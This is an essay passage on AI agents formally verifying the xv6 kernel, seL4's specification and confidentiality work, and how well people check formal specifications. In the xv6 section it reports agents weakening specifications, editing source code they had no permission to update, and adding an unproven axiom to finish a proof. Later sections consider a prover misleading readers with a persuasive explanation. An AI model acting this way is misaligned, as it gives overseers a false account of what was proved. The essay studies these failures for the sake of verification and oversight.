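The tests turned up 35 discrepancies. Many were minor, such as a register with a different starting value. A more serious one was that the model's disk finished tasks in the order it received them, whereas QEMU sometimes reordered them. Correcting this meant changing an invariant of the disk driver and repairing the proofs that used it.

Tests showed that the board kept running old instructions after a program had overwritten them, because it has a separate instruction cache. QEMU doesn't do this, and neither did the model in the version that Kaashoek and Zeldovich published in September, which had no such cache. xv6 didn't clear the instruction cache before starting a new program, so a core might run instructions left over from an old one. The agents could not have found this bug by proving the September theorem.

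The tests are only a sample, and the console and disk tests ran only on QEMU because the other two systems have different devices. A few known mismatches remain. For example, the official processor model fixes the size and layout of the cache that stores address translations, and QEMU's cache behaves differently.

The agents also found a mistake in the official processor model when they couldn't prove an invariant about the table that tracks memory pages. When a program uses a page, the processor marks that page's entry in the table. The model did this without checking whether another core had just cleared the entry, which could restore a deleted entry. The model's developers agreed that this was a mistake. Another bug appeared during the move to Lean, where the translated model always evaluated both halves of "A and B", even when A was false and B should not have run. A proof attempt can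 expose a mistake in the environment model that makes the kernel look unsafe, but it can still succeed if a mistake makes the kernel look safer than it is.

### What the two people did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the layers between the hardware and the final theorem. Their prompts contain about three times as much text as their paper. The median prompt is 13 words, and most are requests like "finish the consoleintr proof". The long ones are mainly what they call design rulings, in which they tell an agent to use a particular abstraction or turn down one it has proposed.

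Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents "not at all good" at introducing abstractions. Their main example is the file system. At first the agents wrote its specifications in terms of the bytes in disk blocks, which made the specifications extremely long and easy to break. The two researchers made the agents define files, directories and inodes (records that each describe one file) and state the specifications in those terms. The agents could then finish proofs they had been unable to finish before.

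Concurrency needed similar help, because somebody had to decide which function or lock owns each piece of shared data. This is awkward for Unix files because a file can have several names in different directories, and its inode stores the number of names. Checking that number directly would mean searching every directory while other cores were changing them. The proof avoids this search by using tokens that exist only in the specifications and proofs. Each name comes with one token, and the inode's number must equal the number of tokens in circulation. Deleting a name returns its token, which proves that the number was at least one and can safely be reduced.

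Once people had settled who owned what, the agents were good at writing the proofs and often ran into real bugs. For example, xv6 uses a special lock to protect the record of each process's parent, but one function changed that record while holding a different lock, so its proof got stuck.

The slowest part of the project was discovering specifications by trial and error. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to strengthen many system call specifications before they could prove the "echo hello world" theorem. The earlier versions were adequate for showing that the kernel was safe, but they described too little of what programs would see. Each attempt revealed one weakness, and repairing it affected many other files, so each round took about an hour.

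### When the agents did not converge

On several large tasks, an agent kept adding lemmas and case distinctions for days without getting closer to the goal. One such task was to prove that the kernel stays safe whatever a user program does. The agent started writing theorems about all the instructions the program might run and all the contents its memory might have. The theorem that Kaashoek and Zeldovich reached on the third attempt uses a single invariant that covers all programs, so it doesn't have to list them.

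Recovery after a power failure also took three attempts. xv6 first writes a group of changes to a log on the disk and then copies them to their proper places. If the power fails in between, the kernel finishes the copying when it restarts. The agents' early invariants were enough to keep the kernel from crashing, but they did not connect the bytes on the disk with files and directories, so the proof of every system call had to show that the file system would still be sound if recovery ran on the particular bytes the call had written. Kaashoek and Zeldovich insisted on two changes. The log would present each group of changes as one step from an old disk to a new one, so that proofs about the code above it did not have to deal with individual writes or recovery. The invariants would also specify which files and directories the blocks represent.

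They trace these failures to not fully understanding the problem themselves when they set the task. They learned what they had left out by watching an agent repeat itself for several days without progress. They then stopped it, threw away its work and gave a new agent a more precise goal. Since they lost little when an attempt failed, they sometimes asked for a proof of a rough specification that they expected to be wrong, to see where the proof would fail.

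At least once, other agents did most of the rethinking. An agent had spent about two days adapting the proof about the kernel's store of recently used disk blocks to the new memory model, and asking it to reconsider its approach hadn't helped. Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked a second agent to review all of its designs, and a third to review them again. The design went back and forth about ten times in a few hours, and each round exposed new problems. The original agent then finished the proof in about two hours. Agents may therefore soon be able to do some of the design work that people did on this project.

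### Altered specifications, an axiom and a vacuous theorem

Early in the project, a single file contained everything about a function, including its specification and its proof. Agents that struggled with a proof would sometimes change the specification to make it easier, or redefine an abstraction so that the specification promised little or nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich responded by splitting the material for each function into four files:

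- the specification;
- facts about the function's machine instructions, mostly generated by a script;
- the proof that those instructions meet the specification;
- a link file, which connects this proof to the proofs of the functions it calls.

The arrangement of files now makes clear which file an agent working on a proof should change and which it should leave alone. It also lets Rocq check many proofs at the same time and keeps agents from interfering with each other's work. It only guides the agents, though, and Rocq still has to check the proofs.

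The agent failed more seriously on "ialloc", a function that finds a free inode for a new file. The function briefly holds no lock, and the proof has to show that no other process can interfere during that time. The agent couldn't prove this. On one attempt it changed xv6's source code to remove the difficulty, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed because the agent had no permission to update the official copy. On another it completed the proof by adding an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The addition showed up in an automatic report that lists every axiom the final theorem relies on.

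The agent had been trying to prove something false, because of a bug in "iput", the function that frees the inode of a deleted file. The kernel also counts how many users each inode in memory has. Suppose two processes, P1 and P2, act in this order:

1. P1 deletes a file. "iput" marks the inode as free on the disk and releases its lock, but the kernel still counts P1 as a user.
2. P2 creates a file and receives the same inode, so the count rises to 2.
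3. P2 deletes its new file. The count falls to 1, and the kernel leaves the inode alone because P1 still seems to be using it.
4. P1 finishes, and the count falls to 0. P1 has already done its part of the freeing, so nobody frees the inode again.

The inode now belongs to no file, and the kernel can't reuse it until the next restart. The fix was to mark the inode as free only after reducing the count. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were at first unsure whether this might break something else, and they added the change to the official version of xv6 only after the whole proof had gone through. If they had accepted the axiom, they could have finished the proof, but the kernel would still have lost inodes.

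The report on axioms could not have caught the failure that came closest to going unnoticed. Near the end of the work on the kernel, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that all the current projects were complete and to archive their documents. The agent replied that crash safety was unfinished. According to that project's document, the theorem was vacuous because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, instead of the disk as the power failure had left it. A kernel that scrambled every file during a power failure could therefore have satisfied the theorem.

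An agent had written this down as one of many bullet points, and neither of the two people had read the document in full. The project's design notes eventually grew to 165,505 lines. The proof was valid and needed no suspicious axiom. Cancelling intermediate specifications could not help either, since that works only when another proof depends on the faulty statement, and none yet did. The later theorem about the console would probably have exposed the mistake, because it requires a file saved before a restart to still exist afterwards.

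### General models, directed in English

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Fable, the most capable of the Claude models, to direct large changes, and the smaller Opus and Sonnet for well-defined tasks. They gave their instructions in English, and the agents kept their shared notes in English. Since Claude is a general model, the xv6 proof is not evidence that a restricted prover could have done the same job.

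It does suggest that such a prover might take over the proofs of whole kernel functions, which account for 445,970 lines, or about 35% of what the agents wrote. The separate files come close to the formal interface that a restricted prover needs, and the smaller models were adequate for individual proofs when they didn't have to plan. But a prover that couldn't read English would have needed someone to turn the design rulings into formal definitions first.

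Kaashoek and Zeldovich don't say how many hours they worked, but their figures give rough limits. Typing the prompts alone would take about 67 hours at 40 words a minute. If both had worked full time on all 102 days, they would have spent just under seven person-months. Even this upper limit is a small fraction of the eleven person-years that seL4's kernel-specific proof took, though it is more than the four person-months for seL4's abstract specification. The comparison is loose because the xv6 figure includes building the whole framework, and seL4's proof also shows that every system call returns.

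Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and the two had worked together on verified file systems for about a decade. That experience must have helped them recognise when an agent had chosen a bad abstraction. A less experienced team might have let the agents continue without making progress for much longer.

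## How proving changes the specification

The fourth premise is that people can settle the specification with little feedback from the prover. Kaashoek and Zeldovich got a good deal of feedback on xv6, where they found many of their specifications by trial and error. seL4 is a better test, because its team counted how often the proofs led it to change what it had written.

### Several hundred corrections

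During the upper refinement proof, Klein and colleagues made about 300 changes to the abstract specification, or about one for every 16 lines, and about 200 to the executable one. Roughly half of the 500 changes dealt with bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier.

Many of the bugs were missing checks on values supplied by user programs. Others were side effects midway through an operation that broke an invariant elsewhere, or wrong assumptions about what would be true at some point during a run. A surprising number were typing mistakes, although the team had tested the executable design fairly well. Even simple mistakes could often crash the kernel or open a security hole.

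The team found 144 more bugs during the lower proof, which covered the C code, but none were deep. On Arm, for example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one part of the code checked for zero. By this stage the specifications needed far fewer changes. The team made 44 to simplify the proof and 34 to expose limits of the implementation, such as the largest identifier that an address space can have. Without these limits, the specifications had described behavior that the code could not provide, and people who build on the kernel need to know them.

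How much work each change would make for people depends on the reason for it. If a prover restates a definition in a more convenient form, it can prove the two forms equivalent, and nobody has to approve the change. When two descriptions of the kernel conflict, someone has to decide which is right. When the code has a limit, its owners have to decide whether that limit is acceptable.

seL4's proofs therefore raised something like 250 questions about bugs and 34 about limits. If each took half an hour to settle, the total would be 142 hours, or a little under one person-month, compared with four for writing the abstract specification. The half hour is only a guess, and a typing mistake would take a minute while a design flaw might take a week. Still, the questions were too numerous to fit the premise, but answering them need not have been a large part of the project.

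The team settled these changes through discussion rather than by exchanging formal statements. Klein and colleagues write that being able to rearrange code "in discussion with the design team" was essential to finishing on time. The designers could predict how a change would affect the kernel's speed. A restricted prover could get some of this information by running a speed test, and it would need to ask the designers for fewer changes, since many of them were meant to save human proof labour.

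### How a correct program can leak

To prove confidentiality, the seL4 team had to change parts of the abstract specification that contained no mistakes but left choices open. Open choices are an advantage for most purposes. If the specification lets the kernel run any ready thread, a theorem about it covers every scheduler that picks a ready thread. But some of those schedulers leak secrets, so confidentiality can't be proved until the specification rules them out.

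A two-line example, close to one that Klein and colleagues give, shows the problem:

- Specification: set v to 0 or 1.
- Program: if the secret is 1, set v to 0; otherwise set v to 1.

The program refines the specification, because it always does one of the two things allowed. Yet anyone who can read v learns the secret. These are the possible values of v:

| | Secret is 0 | Secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
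| Specification | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Program | 1 | 0 |

Both columns contain the same values in the specification's row, so v seems to reveal nothing. Refinement requires only that every value in the program's row also appear in the same column of the specification's row, so the program can drop a different value from each column.

Integrity doesn't have this problem because it concerns one run at a time. If every run the specification allows is harmless, so is every run of the program, because the specification allows all of the program's runs. Confidentiality depends on comparing runs with different secrets, and the sets of possible results for two secrets can match before refinement and differ afterwards.

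Researchers often call this the refinement paradox. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that the name may be an overstatement, since refinement preserves what a specification describes and was never meant to preserve facts about the specification itself. The danger is still real in practice. In an example from Buckley and colleagues, the specification of a random-number generator requires only that it return an integer, so a program that returns a secret number meets it.

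seL4's definition of confidentiality avoids the trap by rejecting such specifications. States that look the same to a partition P must still look the same to P one step later, whichever steps the specification allows. A single state therefore can't have two possible successors that P can tell apart. "Set v to 0 or 1" fails at once if P can read v. A specification that passes has only secure refinements, so the team could prove confidentiality on the abstract specification and carry it down to the code. In return, it had to remove every open choice whose outcome a partition could see.

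Another solution is to attach probabilities to the choices. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) describes a language in which a specification can require v to be decided by a fair coin toss. A program that copies the secret into v then no longer counts as a refinement. This would suit a random-number generator better than a scheduler, which isn't supposed to act at random.

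### What the confidentiality proof cost and found

seL4's abstract specification left choices open in three main places: scheduling, the allocation of hardware identifiers for address spaces, and the order in which the kernel deletes capabilities when it revokes them. Matichuk and Murray, in *Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs*, describe how they replaced such choices with placeholders. Filling a placeholder with "choose anything" gives back the original specification, and filling it with the kernel's actual rule gives a deterministic one. Before the new scheduler was ready, this had changed about 2% of the specification and about 1,000 of 65,000 lines of existing proof. Keeping the original version was worthwhile because theorems such as integrity hold for it whatever the scheduler does, so they survive later changes to the scheduler.

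The whole job was much larger than those figures suggest, because the team also had to update the proof that the code refines the specification.

| Work on confidentiality | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Making the specification deterministic and repairing proofs | 18.5 |
| Changing the scheduler | 1.8 |
| Proving confidentiality | 20.4 |
| Total | 40.7 |

Half of the effort thus went into preparing the kernel and its specification for the proof. (An earlier estimate put the total at 51 person-months, before the team counted its hours more carefully.)

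A machine could have done much of this preparation. The missing rules for the identifiers and the deletion order were already in the executable specification. The scheduler was different, because the existing one let one partition's actions affect when another ran. The team replaced it with a fixed rotation between partitions and kept priorities only for threads within a partition. If a partition has nothing to do during its turn, the processor sits idle. Whether secrecy is worth the lost time depends on what the owners want from the system.

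The proof also exposed several ways in which information could leak. Klein and colleagues report that some were "initially surprising even to those who had worked with seL4 for years". The clearest case is deletion. seL4 destroys an object when the last capability to it disappears. Suppose partitions A and B each hold a capability to the same object, and A deletes its own. The kernel's next step depends on whether B still has one, so A may be able to learn something about B. Murray and colleagues say nobody had explicitly considered this before.

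The team closed the leak without changing the code. Before the partitions start, the system puts a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary into a container that no partition can reach, so the last copy is never deleted. The team had to prove that this was enough, and the theorem now assumes that the spare copies exist.

Other leaks came from how the kernel delivers interrupts and from choices it based on data missing from the abstract specification. Experts had expected most of the proof's findings. They knew, for instance, that the old scheduler didn't isolate partitions and that some message channels carry information both ways. But the deletion leak shows that defenders can learn something new from a proof, even about a system they designed.

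The proof exposed the leak without anyone having to imagine an attacker. It required A's view after a deletion to be the same whatever capabilities B held, but that view depended on B's capabilities. A restricted prover would have got stuck at the same point, but it would have been less help in choosing the remedy, which depended partly on knowing how engineers work. The team banned most interrupts partly because systems of this kind commonly poll their devices anyway.

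People verifying other systems have made similar discoveries. In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025), Sun, Zhao and colleagues verified message passing in the multicore version of ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems that divide programs into partitions. They found that this version contained two hidden channels already known from the single-core version.

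Their simplified example shows how harmless such a channel can look. Program T1 may send messages to T2, but T2 must not send anything to T1. If T2's queue is full, the kernel reports to T1 that the message failed. T2 can therefore signal to T1 by letting its queue fill up or emptying it. The secure version silently drops the message, so T1 can no longer detect whether its messages arrive. Logic cannot settle which version to use, so this is another decision for the owners.

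In the same example, the kernel adds one to a counter before checking whether a message is allowed, then subtracts one if it is not. A proof that compares only the beginning and end of the call misses the change, but a program on another core can detect it. Sun and colleagues solve this by pairing steps of the code with steps of the specification and requiring the security policy to treat both the same way. They report that this adds little work to an ordinary refinement proof. A new project might therefore avoid some of the preparation the seL4 team did.

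Sometimes people learn that a defence doesn't work while they are still trying to state it formally. The kernel has a little data that all partitions share, and its presence or absence in the cache could carry a message. An earlier version of time protection read all of this data at every switch between partitions, which was supposed to leave the cache in a known state. When Buckley and colleagues tried to formalise this step, they realised that it did not. They concluded that no series of ordinary reads and writes can guarantee the cache's state without knowledge of how the hardware decides what to remove.

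### What a late change costs

When a proof leads people to revise a specification, they may also have to redo proofs that were already finished. The seL4 team recorded what several changes to the kernel cost:

| Change | Extent | Proof work |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | About a day of programming | 2–3 days |
| A redesign of the scheduler's queues | Almost every use of the scheduler | 9 person-months |
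| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell design changed and another 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to the proof effort. Reply capabilities took a lot of work because the kernel creates and deletes them on the fly, and both operations are safe only under many conditions. The team had to prove these conditions in many new places. Some did not hold there, so the team had to write special proofs or change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. Klein and colleagues put the work at 17% of the original proof effort, which implies a baseline of about six person-years rather than the full eleven.

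The redesigned scheduler guarantees a simple property that the old one did not: every thread in the queues is ready to run. Proving this across the kernel and verifying the new code took nine person-months.

A change to the specification can require extensive proof repairs even when the kernel's ordinary behaviour stays the same. To reason about caches, Buckley and colleagues added the set of touched addresses to the abstract specification. Hundreds of lemmas about operations leaving the state unchanged became false because those operations now updated that set. Sison (2026) reports in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* that the proofs about invariants, access control and information flow needed repairs under this plan. The team has since removed the main cause of the breakages by taking another approach, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*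 (2026).

New hardware can have the same effect. On 64-bit Arm, the kernel loads data for virtual processors and floating-point arithmetic into physical registers, where it may remain after a switch to another program. The people extending the security proofs needed new techniques to account for this leftover data. The seL4 Foundation has since announced that the confidentiality proof for these processors is complete.

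When people do all the proving, this much effort is a strong reason to get the specification right the first time and then leave it alone. AI provers weaken that reason. On xv6, agents typically needed about half an hour to adapt the proofs to a new version of the code. If repairs are that quick, people can try out a specification, see where the proof fails and revise it. The prover reports more problems this way, but each takes less work to act on. People's attention then becomes the scarce resource, so how clearly the prover can report a problem matters a lot.

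### What a restricted prover could send back

Suppose a function called alloc hands out unused numbers. Matichuk and Murray use a similar function to explain their method. The specification lets alloc return any unused number. The code keeps the unused numbers in a list, initially 1, 2, 3, and always returns the first one. Proving that the code meets this specification is easy.

Now let two programs, A and B, use the function, and add the requirement that A must learn nothing about B. The proof fails, because A can tell from the number it receives whether B has already taken one. A prover could report this in four ways:

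| Report | In this example | Knowledge of the reader needed |
|---|---|---|
| Failed goal | "Show first(free(s)) = first(free(t)), where s and t look the same to A" | None |
| Counterexample | "If B does nothing, A receives 1. If B calls alloc once, A receives 2." | None |
| Weaker theorem | "If B never calls alloc, A learns nothing about B" | Some, to choose an assumption that people might accept |
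| Explanation in English | "A and B share one list. Give each its own." | A good deal |

A specialist could work out the problem from the failed goal. The goal requires the first free number to be the same in any two states that A can't tell apart, but B can change the list without A seeing it. In a real kernel, the goal might fill several pages. A failed goal also doesn't show whether the statement is false or the prover wasn't good enough to prove it.

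A separate program can run both cases in the counterexample and confirm the results, so people can check them without trusting the prover. Both runs must begin when the system starts, because the system might never reach two states taken from the middle of a run, and they would then show only that the prover needs another invariant. Requiring the prover to always report the shortest counterexample it finds also limits its control over what people see. This form would have suited many of seL4's bugs, such as the missing checks on user input. Its main weakness is that a prover may fail to find a counterexample even when one exists, and when it does find one, people still have to work out what to change.

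A weaker theorem shows people what guarantee they can have instead. The 34 limits in seL4's specifications could have been presented this way, for example as a theorem that holds as long as identifiers stay below a certain size. The checker can confirm such a theorem, but not whether the new assumption is reasonable. For instance, "If alloc always fails, A learns nothing about B" is true but useless.

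Logic alone can't determine the best assumption either. Choosing the weakest assumption that makes a theorem true doesn't help, because that assumption is the theorem itself. The result would be circular: "A learns nothing about B if A learns nothing about B". A prover that looks for assumptions the owners would probably accept is starting to model the owners. The owners can avoid this by listing acceptable assumptions in advance, in order of preference, for the prover to try one by one. The seL4 team might well have listed "devices may not interrupt", but it could hardly have included the spare copies of capabilities, since nobody had thought about the leak they prevent.

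Of the four reports, the English explanation is the most useful to a non-specialist and the only one that suggests a repair. To write it well, the prover needs some idea of what the reader already knows and might misunderstand. A prover with that ability could also mislead the reader by writing, "This reveals only one bit, so you can ignore it." A single call does reveal only one bit, but there is no limit on how often B can take a number and give it back, sending A another bit each time.

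People can get some of the clarity without the risk by writing the sentences themselves and letting the prover fill in the blanks, as in "If B calls alloc first, A receives 2 instead of 1." A prover restricted this way can't recommend two lists in words, but it could still offer that repair as code, with a proof that A now learns nothing about B. With separate lists, A may run out of numbers while B has some to spare. The proof would still be valid, because the theorem is only about what A can learn, so the owners would have to notice the shortage themselves.

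## Whether people can tell that a specification says what they mean

The fifth premise is that people can notice problems that a valid proof doesn't reveal, such as A's shortage of numbers. No tool can do this for them entirely. Lahiri (2024) points out in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that a program can compare code with a specification, but no algorithm can guarantee that the specification matches what its owners had in mind.

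### Five conditions for sorting a list

Heiser used a sorting function on microkerneldude to criticise proof-to-code ratios. The same example shows how much a simple intention can leave unstated. In the table, A is the list the function receives and R is the list it returns. The table adds Heiser's five conditions one at a time and gives, for each, a wrong program that meets all the conditions so far.

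| Condition added | Wrong program that still passes | Its result for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. R is a list of whole numbers | Always return the empty list | (empty) |
| 2. R is as long as A | Return A unchanged | 3, 1, 3 |
| 3. No number in R is larger than the next | Return 0, 1, 2 and so on | 0, 1, 2 |
| 4. Every number in R occurs in A | Repeat the smallest number in A | 1, 1, 1 |
| 5. Each number occurs equally often in A and R | None | (only 1, 3, 3 passes) |

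With four conditions, the specification still allows [1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 3] and [3, 3, 3] for the input [3, 1, 3], as well as the correct result, [1, 3, 3]. Heiser writes the ordering condition in symbols but leaves the fifth condition in words, because he is sure he would get it wrong in symbols.

The fifth condition makes two others unnecessary, because if each number occurs equally often in both lists, the lists must have the same length and contain the same numbers. *IronSpec*, a paper by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues on a set of tools for testing specifications, therefore needs only two conditions, the order and the equal counts. It reports that many newcomers to verification write only the order condition.

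A specification is incomplete if it allows a result that people don't want, just as the first four conditions allow 1, 1, 1. It is wrong if it rules out the result they want. For example, someone might reverse the comparison in the third condition, so that only a program that sorts in decreasing order passes, or replace the fifth condition with "R equals A". In the second case, no program can meet the specification for 3, 1, 3, because R would have to be 3, 1, 3, which is out of order.

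A vacuous specification, like a vacuous theorem, has assumptions that exclude the cases that matter. Suppose the writer wants to assume that the numbers in a list A are all different, but writes that the number at position i differs from the number at position j for all i and j, forgetting to add "unless i = j". No number differs from itself, so only the empty list meets the assumption. A program that returns an empty list for an empty list then has a valid proof, whatever it does with other lists.

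Attempting a proof exposes some mistakes in the specification. If the code sorts in increasing order but the specification demands decreasing order, the proof fails and people look for the reason. If the specification is incomplete or vacuous, the proof succeeds, often more easily than it should. Most projects rely on careful reading to find mistakes of this second kind.

### How well people read formal statements

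Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that described formal specifications as easy for people to interpret, none of which had tested this on anyone except its own authors. They then tested it on 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag. Each case showed the starting positions and a rule in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold and when. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rule would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could follow the rule.

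On average, participants got 45% of the cases right. In half of the cases every plan would win, so giving that answer every time would have scored about 50%. When the rule allowed a loss, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many of them found one winning plan and stopped looking. Translating the rule into English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

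Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied students and researchers who had already learned linear temporal logic, a related language that verifiers often use. They began the project after a research talk in which the speaker's introduction to the logic contained a mistake that the speaker and the audience missed. These are the shares of answers that were incorrect in the three later rounds:

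| Participants | Translating a formula into English | Writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing specifications was to leave out an "always". Someone who wants y to hold permanently once x has occurred should write "always (if x, then always y)". Without the second "always", y has to hold only at the moments when x does, so a system would pass even if y stopped holding as soon as x did.

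These results are a problem for both versions of the division of labour. In the strong version, people write the formal statements, a task in which even researchers made a mistake in more than a quarter of their answers. In the weak version, people only approve statements, and readers tend to approve too many of them.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested something close to the weak version. They asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge AI-generated assertions about short functions. Each assertion stated a condition that the function's result must meet. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 for both kinds. Experience made no measurable difference.

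The gap was largest for a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the incorrect assertion gave it as [1, 1]. About 92% of participants recognised that the correct assertion for this function was correct, and 10% recognised that the incorrect one was wrong.

English explanations didn't help overall, even when accurate. When an explanation left out part of the assertion, participants judged 54% of cases correctly, against 63% with no explanation, and felt more confident. I therefore put little weight on studies that only ask readers for their opinion. In *SpecSyn* (2026), for example, 17 graduate students gave AI-generated specifications good marks for clarity and fit, but nobody tested whether they would have noticed a bad one.

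The incorrect assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment each rejected some correct result, so an attempt to prove that the function met the assertion would have exposed them. The evidence that people can recognize incomplete assertions, which a proof doesn't expose, is weaker. Participants' ratings of completeness rose with an independent measure of how many bugs an assertion could catch, but the correlation was only 0.18.

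The participants in these studies spent a few minutes at most on each statement, had no tools and were reading somebody else's work. A team that has worked on one kernel for years would surely do better with its own specification. But specialists don't find it easy either. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who verify software. One interviewee called specifications "harder to understand than the code", and another described getting the intention out of people's heads as the bottleneck.

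### Where verified systems have gone wrong

Flaws in published systems show what careful readers missed in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months examining IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

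- 11 in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk;
- 3 in the tools that run the verification;
- 2 in specifications;
- none in the verified protocols, although they searched specifically for those.

One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. Networks lose messages, so a program that gets no reply sends its request again. If the request is "add 10 to the balance", the server must not carry it out twice. IronFleet's code ensured this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched off this protection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission, and that linearizability, the property they had proved, did not include this protection as they understood the term. So two groups of experts disagreed about what the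 system's main guarantee meant.

The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. An assertion checked that the variable "post" was not empty, but it was inside a block that runs only when "post" contains the word "Uploaded", so it could never fail. Its author had meant to check the photo that went with the post.

The bugs in the shim layer include programming mistakes and false assumptions about the environment the code runs in. One programming mistake was in Verdi, which used line breaks to separate commands but did not check for them in the data users sent, so a user could insert extra commands. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers communicated through a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so an old update could arrive twice and overwrite a newer one.

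Goldweber and colleagues looked only at specifications and found ten bugs in six published systems. In an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, the specification allowed the encryption function to return a single zero byte for any message. The library's code appeared to be correct, because its programmers knew what encryption is for. An incomplete specification does less damage when the people writing the code understand its purpose. An AI that writes code only to satisfy the specification might exploit the gap.

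Some faulty specifications have hidden real vulnerabilities. In January 2022, Notional Finance found that users could spend the same money twice in a verified financial program that was already running. Goldweber and colleagues trace the failure to a part of the specification that was vacuous, which people had not noticed when they inspected it.

Some of the longest experience with verified cryptography comes from HACL*, a library that Firefox and Linux use. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the developers found mistakes in the library's specifications twice in nine years. More often, users found bugs in the about 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the 135,000 lines produced from the verified code.

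A newer library, libcrux, comes from Bhargavan's company, Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that made decryption fail in the Signal messaging app. Three were wrong specifications, and one was a false lemma. *The Verification Facade* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, later raised the count to sixteen across six of Cryspen's projects. The two companies are in a bitter public dispute, but anyone can check the arithmetic in the clearest case.

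That case, from Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), concerns ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging encryption keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. One step multiplies a number x by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. With whole-number division, which always rounds down, the way to do this is to add half the divisor first:

(3,329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) ÷ 2ᵈ, rounded down

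The specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. Adding 1,664 would have been right for the function just above it, which divides by 3,329. For x = 0 and d = 1, the specification gives 1,664 ÷ 2 = 832, but the right answer is 0.

The code in libcrux was correct, so a proof that it met this specification would have failed. But under the project's default settings, the tool accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. The mistake stayed in the specification for about eighteen months. Similar settings hid the false lemma, which states that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit.

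Verification tools can also introduce mistakes. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports that the tool that translates libcrux's source code for the prover can change what the code means, in which case the proof is about a slightly different program.

The counts depend heavily on where researchers looked, so they don't show how common each kind of flaw is. Researchers who examined whole systems found most of the flaws in unverified code and assumptions. But those who examined specifications closely found mistakes there too, including in experts' work.

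### Why a short statement can be hard to check

Reading a specification carefully may not be enough, even if it is as short as supporters of verification often say, because a short claim can depend on many definitions. The rounding mistake involved the number 1,664, which was in one of the many definitions beneath the claim "This code implements the ML-KEM standard." The one-line theorem about xv6 likewise depends on more than 25,000 lines of definitions, most of them about the processor. By Matichuk's idealised count, the final theorem about integrity in seL4 depends on 1,083 definitions.

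If each definition has a 99.9% chance of being right after review, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 1,083 are right is 0.999¹⁰⁸³, or about 34%. This estimate is too low for a real project, because a mistake in a definition that several proofs depend on will probably make one of them fail. Reviewers should therefore check most carefully the definitions that appear only in the top-level theorem.

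Good names make a statement shorter but can hide mistakes. Someone could write the sorting specification as "sorted(R) and same_numbers(A, R)", which looks complete. If the definition of same_numbers covers only length and membership, the specification still allows 1, 1, 1, but a reader who knows what "same numbers" means in English may never check the definition. In earlier experiments that Siu and colleagues review, computer scientists trained in a formal language sometimes fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to familiar things. The rules in the capture-the-flag study had only 17 to 49 symbols each, and within that range length had no significant effect on accuracy.

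### Ways of checking a specification

People have at least six ways besides reading to check that a specification matches what they mean, and a machine can help with most of them. If reading were the only way, the fifth premise would be very doubtful.

When a specification describes a calculation, the simplest way to check it is to run it. Anyone who had run the ML-KEM specification on zero would have seen 832 and known that something was wrong. The five sorting conditions can't be run, because they describe a result but not how to find it.

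People can test a specification by choosing an input and a result, deciding whether the specification ought to accept the pair, and checking whether it does. The seL4 team tests even its verified code, partly to confirm that system calls do what the developers intended, which it describes as "testing the specification". Goldweber and colleagues turn such tests into small proofs. In one example, a sorting specification requires only that the result be in order. They try to prove that it rejects 42, 500 as a result for 42, 1, 500. The proof fails, so they try to prove that the specification accepts this result, and that proof succeeds, which confirms the bug. Tests find mistakes only in the cases tried, although a computer can try a great many. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that randomly generated tests exposed faults in published, human-written specifications.

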